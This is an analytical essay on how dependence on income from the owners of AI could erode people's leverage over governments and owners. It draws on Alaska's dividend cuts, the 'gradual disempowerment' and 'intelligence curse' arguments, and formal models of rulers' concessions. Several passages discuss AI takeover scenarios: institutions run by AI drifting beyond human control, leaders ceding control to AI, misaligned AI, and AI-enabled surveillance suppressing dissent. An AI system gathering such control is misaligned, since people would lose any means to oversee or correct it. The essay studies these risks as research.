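# Power without economic leverage: how mass dependence on the owners of AI could weaken accountability

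## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

If artificial intelligence comes to do most of the work that people now do for pay, most households will need another source of income. The likeliest source is a share of AI profits, distributed by governments or companies. The best-known version is universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Some leaders of the AI industry favour similar schemes. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed that people own a share of the productivity AI generates, and that Elon Musk has called for a government-funded "Universal High Income".

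One argument about dependence on the owners of AI concerns power more than money. It holds that people who lived on payments from these owners could not resist a cut, because they would have no work to withhold and would contribute little tax, and that the owners would have less and less reason to answer to them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as does the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). The main reply is that benevolent owners could be relied on.

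### A payment cut in half

A hypothetical household has two adults and a child. AI systems now do the bookkeeping and delivery planning that the adults used to do, and neither has found other work. Their whole income is $4,000 a month from a national fund, which is funded by a levy on AI profits. In November they learn that the monthly payment will fall to $2,000 from January.

They cannot strike, because nobody employs them. They pay some sales tax, but with money the fund gave them. They can vote at the next election, write to a newspaper, join a march, and go to court if some law promises them the full sum. A million households in the same position could fill the capital's squares or block its roads, and might well swing an election, but they could not stop production by staying at home, because it no longer depends on their work.

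Nothing like this exists yet on a large scale. The closest example is a pilot called the AI Dividend, in which two non-profit groups pay $1,000 a month for a year to each of 25 to 50 workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The organisers started with $300,000 and hope that AI companies will contribute more, but Thubron thinks getting them to do so will be hard (*$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*).

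A similar cut happened in Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from the Permanent Fund, built from state oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, reducing it from $2,052 to $1,022, and the legislature did not override him. One serving and two former legislators then sued. According to the case summary in Justia's *Wielechowski v. Alaska*, they argued that a 1976 constitutional amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income without a yearly budget vote, which would put the money beyond the reach of a veto. KTOO's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD cuts* reported that the state's Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the law behind the dividend falls under a constitutional ban on dedicating funds to particular purposes.

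Alaska's politicians still bargain over the size of the dividend every year. The budget that reached the state House floor in April 2026 included a dividend of roughly $3,800, which the House cut to roughly $1,500, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). In October residents began to receive $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief, a sum that El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026) attributes to a legislative bill. Keithley (2026) estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, a newsletter that campaigns against the cuts, that the formula still in state law would have given about $3,900.

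Alaska's dividend illustrates *discretionary support*, meaning income or services that the payer may lawfully reduce or stop at will. The opposite is an enforceable entitlement, which a court will order the payer to honour. Support can look like an entitlement because a statute sets a formula for it, yet still be discretionary. The Alaskan episode doesn't test what happens to people without economic leverage, because Alaskans have jobs and nobody lives on $1,200 a year. The cut also doesn't prove a lack of accountability, since the House that lowered the dividend also added $148 million for public schools, and its members have to face the voters.

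### Owners, labour share and accountability

The *owners* are the people, firms or states that control AI models, data centres and chips, and the income from them. They may or may not pay the household directly. In the invented case, a government taxes the owners and passes the money on, so the household needs a hold over the government, and the government needs one over the owners. Either can fail while the other survives. Amodei worries mostly about the government losing its hold over the owners, with a small and very rich group in effect steering government policy.

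The *labour share* is the part of national income that people receive for work rather than for owning capital. If a country's income is $100 and wages and salaries come to $60, the labour share is 60%. The figure matters for living standards, but it also gives a rough idea of how much of the economy's output still depends on people who could refuse to produce it. The measure is rough because a badly paid group may be hard to do without.

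*Accountability* is the ability of those affected by a decision to demand reasons for it and to punish or replace whoever made it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives a similar definition, which is widely used by scholars: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, though they need not follow every time and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a fault and leave parliament to press the minister. Where no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information. Openness and prior consultation are therefore not enough. If the fund's board published a long explanation of the cut and held hearings in every city, the household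 would be informed and heard, but the board would still be unaccountable unless somebody could impose consequences on it for a bad decision.

### Four kinds of leverage

*Economic leverage* is the power to win concessions by withholding something that others need. The plainest example is work, but people can also withhold taxes or their business as customers. In *Can Power from Below Change the World?*, the sociologist Frances Fox Piven (2008) asks why people at the bottom of a society sometimes win, even though they lack the things usually listed as sources of power (money, prestige, command of armed men). She attributes this to what she calls interdependent power: the people at the top rely on the cooperation of those below, who can withdraw it. In an interview with the magazine Global Dialogue, she gives the example of maids and nannies. If they stay away, the lawyers and accountants who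 employ them may be unable to go to work either, and the disruption spreads from there. A nanny doesn't need wealth or connections to have this leverage, but she does need to be hard to replace at short notice.

People without work would seem to keep one form of economic leverage, their spending as customers. Mureithi points out that businesses lose customers when households lose income, and some conclude that owners will always need to give the public money to spend. This argument has force for a single firm, which can lose buyers to a rival in a boycott, but it is much weaker for the owners as a group. If they put $100 into the fund and the household spends $100 in their shops, they get their money back but no longer have the goods. They would have been richer in real terms if they had kept the goods or used the same machines to make something they wanted for themselves.

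*Electoral leverage* is the power to remove a government or deny it office. The obvious objection to the whole argument is that people will keep this power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, says that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

*Coercive leverage* comes from using force or refusing to supply it. Crowds can revolt. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives the examples of police officers who stand back and let a protest bring down a government, and soldiers who mutiny. Removing this leverage would take different technology from the kind that replaces office workers. A state might automate its accountants long before it had machines that could replace police on the street, and until then it would need the loyalty of people whose relatives lived on the fund.

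Blockades belong here too, and one of Piven's examples complicates the argument. In Argentina, unemployed workers known as *piqueteros* blocked roads until the government introduced unemployment subsidies, by her account the first in Latin America. They had no jobs to strike from, but they could still disrupt traffic. Whether that would work against an automated economy depends on how much that economy relies on public roads, and on what people or machines the authorities could send to clear them.

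*Moral leverage* acts on a decision-maker's conscience or reputation. Unlike the other three kinds of leverage, it works only on someone who already cares, even if just about how he looks, so it counts as a form of goodwill in this argument.

The division loosely follows the sociologist Michael Mann, who, in Piven's summary, distinguishes economic, military, ideological and political power. The four kinds affect one another, and much of the disagreement about the argument is over how far the power of the vote depends on the power to strike. Amodei thinks it depends heavily. In his view, the economy's need for the population has been a backstop for democracy, and the social contract may stop working without it. There is some historical support for a link. A forum post, *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, observes that industry brought workers together in cities where they could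 organise, while states came to rely on ordinary citizens' taxes and their willingness to make sacrifices in war. The same post concedes that there is no single accepted theory of which of these changes caused democracy. If votes carry weight on their own, the household still has considerable political power after it has lost its job.

*Formal power* is power that the law grants, such as a vote. *Actual power* comes from resources, organisation or force, and a person can have much of one and little of the other. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) stresses that elections are compatible with great inequalities of wealth and influence, which few would dispute. Its further claim that democratic oversight does nothing to reverse the unequal effects of private power is too strong. Carvalho notes that every advanced economy built a welfare state, with pensions, unemployment insurance and public schools.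 But he adds that they did so to stave off the threat of socialist revolution, so the example leaves open how much elections contributed.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. AI replaces most human labour, so that few people can do work for which anyone will pay a living wage.
2. The income that used to go to workers flows to the owners.
3. Most people come to depend on transfers, whether from the owners directly or from a state that taxes them.
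4. People in this position can no longer impose serious costs on whoever pays.
5. Their support, and the accountability of those who provide it, then rest on goodwill.

The first step is a forecast, and the evidence for or against it comes from employment and wage figures and tests of what AI systems can do. Carvalho presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome. Amodei, whose company sells the technology, thinks broad replacement is much more likely, because he expects AI to also be able to do the new jobs that usually appear when old ones go. The argument can apply even if AI doesn't replace all human work, but the work left to people matters. Amodei observes that while machines do 90% of a job, people can still prosper by doing ten times as much of the other 10%. The people who do the remaining work might also have great economic leverage. A few thousand technicians who keep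 data centres running could halt more of the economy than any miners' union ever did, though nothing would oblige them to do so on behalf of the household with the halved payment.

National accounts, profit figures and studies of competition are relevant to the second step. Owners would capture less if many firms sold near-identical AI and undercut one another, because buyers would then get much of the gain as lower prices. *How to Count AIs* says that who gets the gains is a hard economic question that depends on how strongly buyers and sellers in many markets respond to prices. Low prices would reduce the household's bills, but they would not give it anything it could withhold as leverage.

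Step 3 nearly follows from the first two, but there is a large exception for families that own enough shares or land to live off them, who would themselves be small owners. The relevant evidence is therefore about who holds wealth and how much of it would still yield an income after wages had gone.

Data on AI cannot settle the fourth step, on which the rest of the argument depends, because the situation it describes has not arisen. The evidence is indirect and comes from formal models of bargaining between rulers and ruled, the history of groups that the powerful did and did not need, the record of governments funded by oil, and experiments with taxes and windfalls. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) presents the fiscal version of the step, in which a state that raises most of its revenue from AI capital, and little from workers, loses its incentive to look after its citizens.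 Carvalho likewise writes that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income. Both claims are stronger than the argument needs, since fear of riots and of losing the next election would still be incentives. The argument requires only that these remaining incentives be too weak to protect people when whoever pays them wants the money for something else.

The fifth step is that nobody could hold the owners to the payment. This does not require the owners to be cruel, and the payment might rise every year for decades. The relevant evidence is the experience of pensioners, disabled people and others who already live without working, and the record of rich donors in keeping their promises.

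### Poverty, comfortable dependence and loss of say

People who discuss AI and jobs tend to conflate three outcomes. Poverty is having too little to live on. Comfortable dependence is having enough, but from a source one does not control. Loss of political say means that one's wishes no longer affect what the powerful do, and it can happen to people at any income.

The size of the payment separates the first from the other two. Thubron reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, has suggested that AI-driven growth could raise a basic income to $10,000 a month. If that payment were halved, a household would still have $5,000 and would not be poor, but it would be no more able to resist the cut than a household on a smaller payment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any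 real influence over the direction of civilisation. By the paper's definition, they must also have lost every realistic means of regaining that influence, and the paper does not treat dependence alone as enough to cause this. Most pensioners, for example, depend on transfers, but politicians still court them.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one outcome may not fix another. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, argues that lifting everyone above a minimum is not enough, because extreme inequality threatens democracy even where nobody is destitute. He would also give people a share of profits. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* also sets two goals, reducing the inequality that AI may cause and strengthening democracy against the effects of whatever inequality remains.

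The argument can therefore be right that people will lose their say even if it is wrong that they will become poor. Critics who respond with forecasts of abundance address only the claim about poverty. Some supporters also blur the two claims. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* supports its warning by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the warning does not depend on it, because a state can pay its people well without being accountable to them.

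## The argument as it has been made about AI

Five versions of the argument appeared between January 2022 and January 2026. In all five, people whose work AI replaces lose economic leverage. The versions differ on whether the owners will eventually lose power too, how losing work leads to losing political influence, and how quickly this would happen.

### Bargaining power and fixed fortunes

The Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) made the earliest version of the argument in *The Turing Trap*, published ten months before ChatGPT. He criticises the old ambition of building machines that imitate people. He argues that machines able to do workers' jobs can replace them, and that workers then lose bargaining power in both the economy and politics and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. When machines augment people, by helping them do things they could not do alone, people can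 still insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thinks that augmentation would also create far more value, but that engineers, executives and policymakers have too strong an incentive to automate.

In *Turing Transformation*, Agrawal et al. (2023) doubt that research aimed at matching human performance must end this way, because automating a task can give many workers more job options. A navigation app, for example, can spare taxi drivers years of memorising streets, so many more people can do the job. This is a good answer to the fear of fewer jobs but a weaker one to the fear of lost leverage, because drivers whom almost anyone can replace have little to gain from a strike. The answer also depends on machines leaving part of the job to people, and a self-driving taxi leaves them very little.

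Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), considers a world in which AI can do nearly all mental and physical work in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human abilities in every area. Laine uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software as well as the money to buy them. Today, a rich company that wants better engineers has to find them and persuade them to join, and some would rather start a competitor. With AGI, it could buy more computing power instead. Laine concludes that money would buy results more reliably than ever, and that people could no longer rise through exceptional work.

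*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, explains why the distribution of wealth might then stay the same. If everybody has an equally good AI adviser, everybody earns about the same rate of return. Suppose one family starts with $10 million, another with $100,000 and a third with nothing, and investments grow tenfold. The first two families now have $100 million and $1 million, still a ratio of 100 to 1, and the third still has nothing. Families that spent less of their returns would slowly gain on the others, but a family without capital could not do this because it would have no returns to save.

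Some readers objected that newcomers often beat richer rivals. Google, for instance, invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and still fell behind OpenAI. But the skilled people in that race could leave Google for a rival, and Laine describes a world in which companies no longer need such people.

Laine later added a note to the essay because many readers thought it was about inequality or personal savings. His main point, he wrote, is that society will have less incentive to care about people, while those who already hold power become more effective and more entrenched. Even his best case, a richer and more unequal Norway where everyone lives well on the proceeds of AI, has no social mobility. The child in the household with the halved payment might grow up comfortably there, but she could not work her way into the group that sets the payment.

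### States that no longer need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. They think the second reason may matter more. Nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without this dependence, so its effect is easy to overlook. They call the step-by-step loss of human influence as machines take over this work and thought *gradual disempowerment*. It does not require a sudden jump in what AI can do or a deliberate grab for power.

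They argue that as a government collects less tax from workers, it has less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive, much as in a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil.

They also argue that automated forces would end governments' worry that soldiers or police will refuse orders, and that AI surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it had any effect.

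Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about law. At present, people write, interpret and enforce laws, using some judgement. If AI systems took over much of this work, the rules might become too complex for people to use. A legal right to a monthly payment would then be worth less, since its holders might not be able to work out how to enforce it.

Governments would also have reasons to automate. AI systems could cost less than officials, might give a country a military advantage and, if they stayed under control, would not take bribes or build rival power bases. The result could look like success, with less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people might be richer than today but have less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land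 and energy.

They do not think redistribution solves the problem. The state depends on people when they fund it, but if it supports them out of AI wealth, they depend on it and it gains economic leverage over them. This goes further than the claim that recipients cannot resist a cut, because a government could also threaten a cut to discourage a march or a road blockade. Dependence would then weaken people's other kinds of leverage.

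Most of this argument is reasoning from incentives. For evidence, Kulveit and colleagues briefly cite historians and political scientists, and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, where they think the need for educated citizens helped turn autocracies into democracies. Other causes could explain those cases, and the brief citations don't rule them out.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and large companies care about ordinary people for two reasons. People provide a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats. Silicon Valley firms gave engineers free meals and did their laundry because rivals wanted the same engineers. Governments build schools partly because educated people produce more that can be taxed. Drago and Laine call the loss of this incentive to invest in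 people, once AI does the work, the *intelligence curse*. They suggest watching where public revenue comes from. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They would take a rise towards the share that oil provides in oil states as a sign that the curse had set in. They also expect competition between states to discourage generosity, since a country that taxed AI to fund a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

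However, AI directly removes only the first of their two reasons. Votes and the threat of revolt would remain unless something else weakened them. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and drones to weaken both in autocracies. They are less gloomy about democracies. They accept that Norway escaped the usual effects of oil wealth because it already had strong institutions, but doubt that many countries could copy it. So by their account, a well-run democracy might keep looking after people whose work it did not need. Their bleaker conclusion, that ordinary people would have to rely on charity, holds only where institutions fail.

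In an essay published in January 2026, Amodei shares the view that democracy depends on the economy's need for people, but he worries most about private fortunes. John D. Rockefeller's wealth equalled about 2% of US national income in his day. Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, had already passed that share when Amodei wrote, and Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes well into the trillions. He sees the ties between government and the technology industry as an early sign of trouble. Data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, the government supports the industry's case against regulation, and technology companies are reluctant to criticise the government. That reluctance slightly weakens his argument, since companies that are afraid to criticise a government do not yet control it.

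These authors also have different speeds in mind. Amodei thinks AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its recent rate. In an earlier essay, Drago expected society to be locked into the outcome one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most paid work became widely available. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more gradual change. Voters would have several elections in which to notice and respond to a slow loss of leverage, but a fast one might happen entirely between two elections.

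### Whether the owners lose power too

Kulveit and colleagues expect almost everyone to lose influence eventually, including the people who nominally run companies and states. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long forum post that some of the paper's authors answered, disputes this. Its writer accepts that states lose a reason to serve citizens whose labour has no value, and that power could then gather among a few officials, executives and owners of capital, but sees no reason why these few should lose it too. If wages disappear, the writer argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax away more than half of it.

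The critic also points out that only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If truthful AI advisers warned them that competing would leave them all without power, they should be able to agree not to do it. This assumes that the AI is not *misaligned*, or pursuing goals its developers never intended. Under that assumption, the critic guesses that all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

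One of the paper's authors replied that people can keep formal power after losing actual power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has very little say in how it is spent. Likewise, AI systems in a ministry might serve the ministry as an institution, leaving the minister to approve whatever they produce. Another participant objected that British kings were forced to give up power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. That weakens the analogy, because organised opponents took power from the kings, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a drift that nobody plans.

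Another reply in defense of the argument was that leaders might knowingly give up control. A ruler or company head could accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and anyone who refused might fall behind those who accepted.

They also disagreed about how well ownership protects people. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) says that humanity could live off an AI economy while contributing almost nothing to it, but that this is unlikely to happen by default under competition. The paper's defenders added that it is hard to pick the right investments during an upheaval, and that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy into OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter noted that rules on who can invest restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Such rules would help rich investors pull ahead of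 everyone else without giving machines an advantage over humans.

Property rights also need a state to enforce them. The critic asked why people would depend on that enforcement more than they do now. The answer was that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. This is probably the discussion's most useful exchange on dependence, because it shows that work is a fallback as well as a source of leverage. An employee who cannot win a strike can look for another job, but the household whose payment was halved has no other way to earn the missing $2,000.

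Neither side disputes that people in that position would lose their economic leverage. Whether the owners keep control still matters to those people. They could try to persuade or sue the few humans in charge, but if AI-run institutions drifted beyond anyone's control, even a generous owner could not guarantee the payment.

### Whether people's work keeps its value

The argument assumes that AI will leave most people without work that pays a living wage. History gives some reason to doubt this. Amodei notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and that only a few per cent do now, yet the economy returned to full employment each time machines took over work. He would still bet strongly against this happening with AI, partly because he expects AI to be able to do the new jobs too. AI is also improving faster than earlier technologies did, and developers can train away its weaknesses,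 often within months, as they did when image generators drew hands with too many fingers. AI also seems to overtake less able workers first, so he fears that retraining will not help them.

One common reply is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 1,000 contracts or plan 100 delivery routes in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or plan one route. The system gives up ten contracts for each route it plans, while the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to plan routes. But the system could plan the same route in 36 seconds, so nobody would pay more for an hour of the person's work than 36 seconds of the system's time is worth. If the system costs $10 an hour to run, the person can earn at most ten cents an hour.

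Amodei accepts the principle but doubts that it would protect people, for two reasons that also apply in this example. The wage may be far too low to live on, and the trade is not worth making if the system needs more than 36 seconds to hand over the task and check the result.

The outcome depends heavily on the price of AI. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* reports an argument by the economics writer Noah Smith that limits on energy and computing would reserve AI for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people, even where AI could do them better. If demand for those valuable tasks pushed the price of the system's time to $3,000 an hour, the person planning routes could earn up to $30. Wages would hold up only as long as computing stayed scarce, and AI companies have a strong incentive to build more. The shortage could also hurt people as consumers, since they would compete with data centres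 for electricity.

People might also keep jobs in which being human is part of what they sell. In *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss a "relational sector" of goods and services that customers value partly because a human was involved. Live theatre and personal care are plausible examples. Companies can build more chips but not more people, so such work could keep its price as other things became cheap.

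Amodei is less sure here, but he doubts that this could employ nearly everyone. He says that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his sister preferred its bedside manner to that of her care providers during a difficult pregnancy. Drago and Laine object that demand for human workers doesn't help if no one can pay them. Even if parents want a human teacher, for example, someone has to fund the school.

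A large relational sector would restore some leverage. Owners who insisted on human nurses would depend on them, much as the lawyers in Piven's example depend on their nannies, and would have to take a nurses' strike seriously. The strike would make the owners' lives less comfortable, but the automated part of the economy would keep earning them money throughout.

Wages can also rise while the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from a simple identity:

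wage per hour = labour share × output per hour

Workers who produce $100 an hour and receive 60% of it earn $60. If automation raises output to $150 an hour and cuts their share to 50%, they earn $75. Autor and Kausik prove that, under certain conditions, wages are highest at one particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. Automation that lowers the share raises wages when the share is above that level and reduces them when it is below.

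They estimate that the labour share was above this level in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the share goes with a wage rise of about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also cite official figures in which the US share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. This fall is hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' description of the share as remarkably stable for over a century.

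This is a serious objection to treating a falling labour share as proof that workers are getting poorer. It offers no reassurance if AI replaces nearly all work, because the same identity gives a wage of zero when the labour share is zero. The estimates are averages from years before today's AI, and they assume competitive markets. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall where owners enlarge their share through market power.

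Higher pay would not necessarily preserve leverage either. In a competitive economy, the labour share is also a rough measure of how much output falls when people work slightly less. In the example, a strike that removed 1% of all working hours would cut output by 0.6% before the automation and by 0.5% after it. The loss would be larger in dollars, because the economy has grown, but smaller relative to what the owners have left. Workers could therefore be better paid and still find it harder to force a concession. Autor and Kausik themselves warn that if workers own little of the capital, the shift could threaten the stability of democratic governments.

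### Whether votes can protect people on their own

Even if work lost its value, people would still have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and even explain what the law is. That would make it harder for voters to follow what a government was doing. But it doesn't mean politicians would stop wanting to win elections. A party that halved the main income of most of the electorate would still have to justify that to voters, however complicated its legislation was.

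Kulveit answers replies of this kind more generally by calling them *shell games*, after the street trick in which the pea always turns out to be under another cup. Someone who hears that automation will weaken workers says that the state will redistribute the gains. If the objection is that the state may stop responding to people it does not need, they say that democratic institutions and shared values will keep it responsive. If those values might drift once AI produces most of what people read and watch, they say that regulation or the market will deal with that. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but each relies on another system that AI may be weakening at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues give the tobacco industry as an example of how problems in one system spread to others, since for decades it used its money to influence both public policy and popular attitudes.

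Suppose people have three protections, each with a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one cause brings down all three together, the chance is 20%.

The shell-games reply therefore weakens the idea that having many protections should make us confident, but it doesn't show that any of them will fail. The forum critic said that economic power, culture and the state work tolerably well for people now, and asked why they wouldn't keep one another working well. One of the paper's defenders answered that the opposite could easily happen. Neither offered evidence on which is more likely. Such evidence would have to come from places where people kept the vote after their rulers had stopped needing their work or taxes.

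In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that scenarios like *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) leave out conflict. In these scenarios, he argues, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, and the expectation of AGI could likewise cause upheaval before AGI arrives. Jedlička calls this upheaval a *social singularity*. His criticism is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses protest and revolution, but mainly as things that AI would make less effective.

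If Jedlička is right, the years before AI replaces most work matter a great deal, because workers who expected to lose their leverage would still have it and could strike or vote for guarantees. But Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop investing in human skills that AI will soon match, which would weaken workers before AI could replace them. Workers might still win a guarantee of lifelong support in that period, but it would last only if whoever granted it kept honouring it after workers were no longer needed.

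## Formal models of why rulers and owners make concessions

Whether anyone would honour such a guarantee depends on what they would lose by breaking it. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this problem, mostly about kings, dictators and landowners. In a formal model, each party has a goal and a few choices, and the modeller works out what each would do. The model can't prove that real rulers behave that way, but it shows which conditions a conclusion depends on, and so which of those conditions AI might remove.

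### A ruler who takes a share of output

In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was unusually active against bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to them. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why. A roving bandit takes what he can and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything he could steal. A bandit who stays and taxes the same people every year earns more if they prosper. He therefore gains by taking only part of their income, protecting them from other thieves and providing *public goods*, such as peace and a stable currency, that raise the income he can tax. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

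Olson and Martin McGuire set out the mathematics in 1996, and Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate it briefly. Suppose the ruler collects a share t of all output. He wants the largest possible surplus:

surplus = t × output − spending on public goods

A ruler who takes a share t of output pays the full cost of public goods but collects only t of each dollar they add to output. He therefore spends until the last dollar of public goods adds 1/t dollars. If he takes a third of output, he stops when the last dollar adds three dollars, although further spending that added two dollars for each dollar spent would still make the country richer. He raises t until a higher rate would shrink the economy so much that he collected less.

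AI would reduce the ruler's return on public goods that make people more productive. Suppose he takes 30% of output and a school programme costs $1 billion. If educated workers add $5 billion to output, he collects $1.5 billion and builds the schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schools add only $500 million, he collects $150 million and has no financial reason to build them. He might still build a power station for data centres because it would raise output, and he might fund disease control because epidemics threaten him too. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse rests on the same reasoning.

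The model also explains why a democratic majority might tax less than a dictator. Suppose the dictator's preferred rate is one third. At that rate, the last dollar he collects reduces national income by three dollars, and his third of the loss cancels his gain. A ruling majority that earned a third of national income in the market would also lose a dollar of its own earnings, so it would choose a lower rate. McGuire and Olson found that a majority with a large enough share of market income would take nothing for itself and treat the minority as well as it treated its own members.

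Olson did not consider voters who earn nothing. By the same reasoning, a majority that lived entirely on transfers would want the dictator's tax rate, since a fall in output would hurt it only by reducing tax revenue. Such voters would increase the levy on AI profits until it raised the most money. That might suit the household with the halved payment, but it would give owners a stronger reason to fear elections than they have today.

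A ruler's interest in his subjects' prosperity depends on how long he plans to stay in power. Olson notes that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. A ruler with a longer view would like to promise never to do this, because people who believed him would invest more. But he can overrule any judge, so they have reason to doubt him. This is a *commitment problem*, in which people do not believe a promise because whoever makes it will later be free, and tempted, to break it. Robbing investors reduces later investment, which gives a ruler at least some reason to keep his promise to them. He would not have that reason to keep a promise to a household with nothing to invest.

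All of this assumes that the ruler maximises profit like a business. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not. Olson allows for rulers with expensive tastes, and mentions how much Soviet output went on what the dictators wanted. But his model does not cover a ruler who would sacrifice output itself for an ideology, or an AI company that cared more about winning a race than about income.

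### Taxpayers who can leave

Olson's dictator decides everything himself. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, explain why a ruler might let some of his subjects influence policy. A government that needs money can bargain with the people it wants to tax, who pay more willingly if it follows policies they like. The more mobile their assets, the better the bargain they may get. In simplified form, the price of ignoring a group is

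lost revenue = tax rate × value of the assets the group would move or hide

Suppose a kingdom's merchants and landowners each own assets worth 1,000 in total and pay a 10% tax on them every year. Both groups oppose a war. If the king fights it anyway, the merchants send 40% of their goods abroad and he loses 40 a year. The landowners can't move their land, but perhaps they hide 5% of it from the tax collector, which costs the king 5 a year. He will therefore listen to the merchants much more closely, even though the two groups are equally rich.

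The rise of parliaments in western Europe inspired Bates and Lien's model. They thought it helped explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins, because rulers give control over policy to particular groups that have something to tax.

People whose work no longer yields tax cannot gain influence by threatening to leave. Their departure may even benefit those in power. If the household with the halved payment emigrated, the fund would save $24,000 a year.

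Owners of AI would be in a much stronger position, though not with all their assets. They can copy a model to another country and can often book profits abroad, but they can't move a finished data centre. The economist Raymond Vernon called a similar pattern among multinational companies the *obsolescing bargain*. A company can demand good terms before it invests, but the host government has more bargaining power once the factory or mine is built. Chips age quickly, so AI companies would soon have new investment to bargain with. A government would probably find it easier to tax existing data centres than to impose terms on new ones.

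The conference paper *Taxation of the Rich and the Origins of Constitutionalism* proposes a different account of how parliaments took hold, in which powerful groups wanted regular negotiations with the ruler only when he could compel them to pay tax. If that is right, owners would have little use for a parliament unless they were taxed, in which case they would want more control over it. Taxing AI companies would not in itself give the household a voice, but a parliament that owners needed would at least be harder to abolish.

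### Why elites share power when promises would cost less

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the commitment problem to explain why elites gave the vote to people who could use it to tax them. In a 2000 paper and a 2006 book, they consider a poor majority that can threaten revolt only occasionally, for instance during a recession. The elite could offer money to prevent a revolt, but the majority knows that the elite would have no reason to keep paying once the danger had passed. Giving the majority the vote is a more believable concession because it changes who sets taxes even when there is no threat of revolt.

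An example with invented numbers shows when money is not enough. Suppose a revolt would bring the majority 10 a year for 20 years, or 200 in total. The most the elite can pay in a threatening year is 30, and it pays nothing in other years. In each year after this one there is a 10% chance of a new threat. The majority can expect

30 now + (19 later years × 10% × 30) = 87

which is far less than 200. If the elite instead grants the vote, and the majority uses it to collect 15 a year, the majority gets 300 and has no reason to revolt. The elite would rather pay that than lose everything. But if a threat were likely in half of all years, the same promise of money would be worth 315, and the elite could keep the vote to itself. So the elite has most need to share power when the public's threat is serious but rare.

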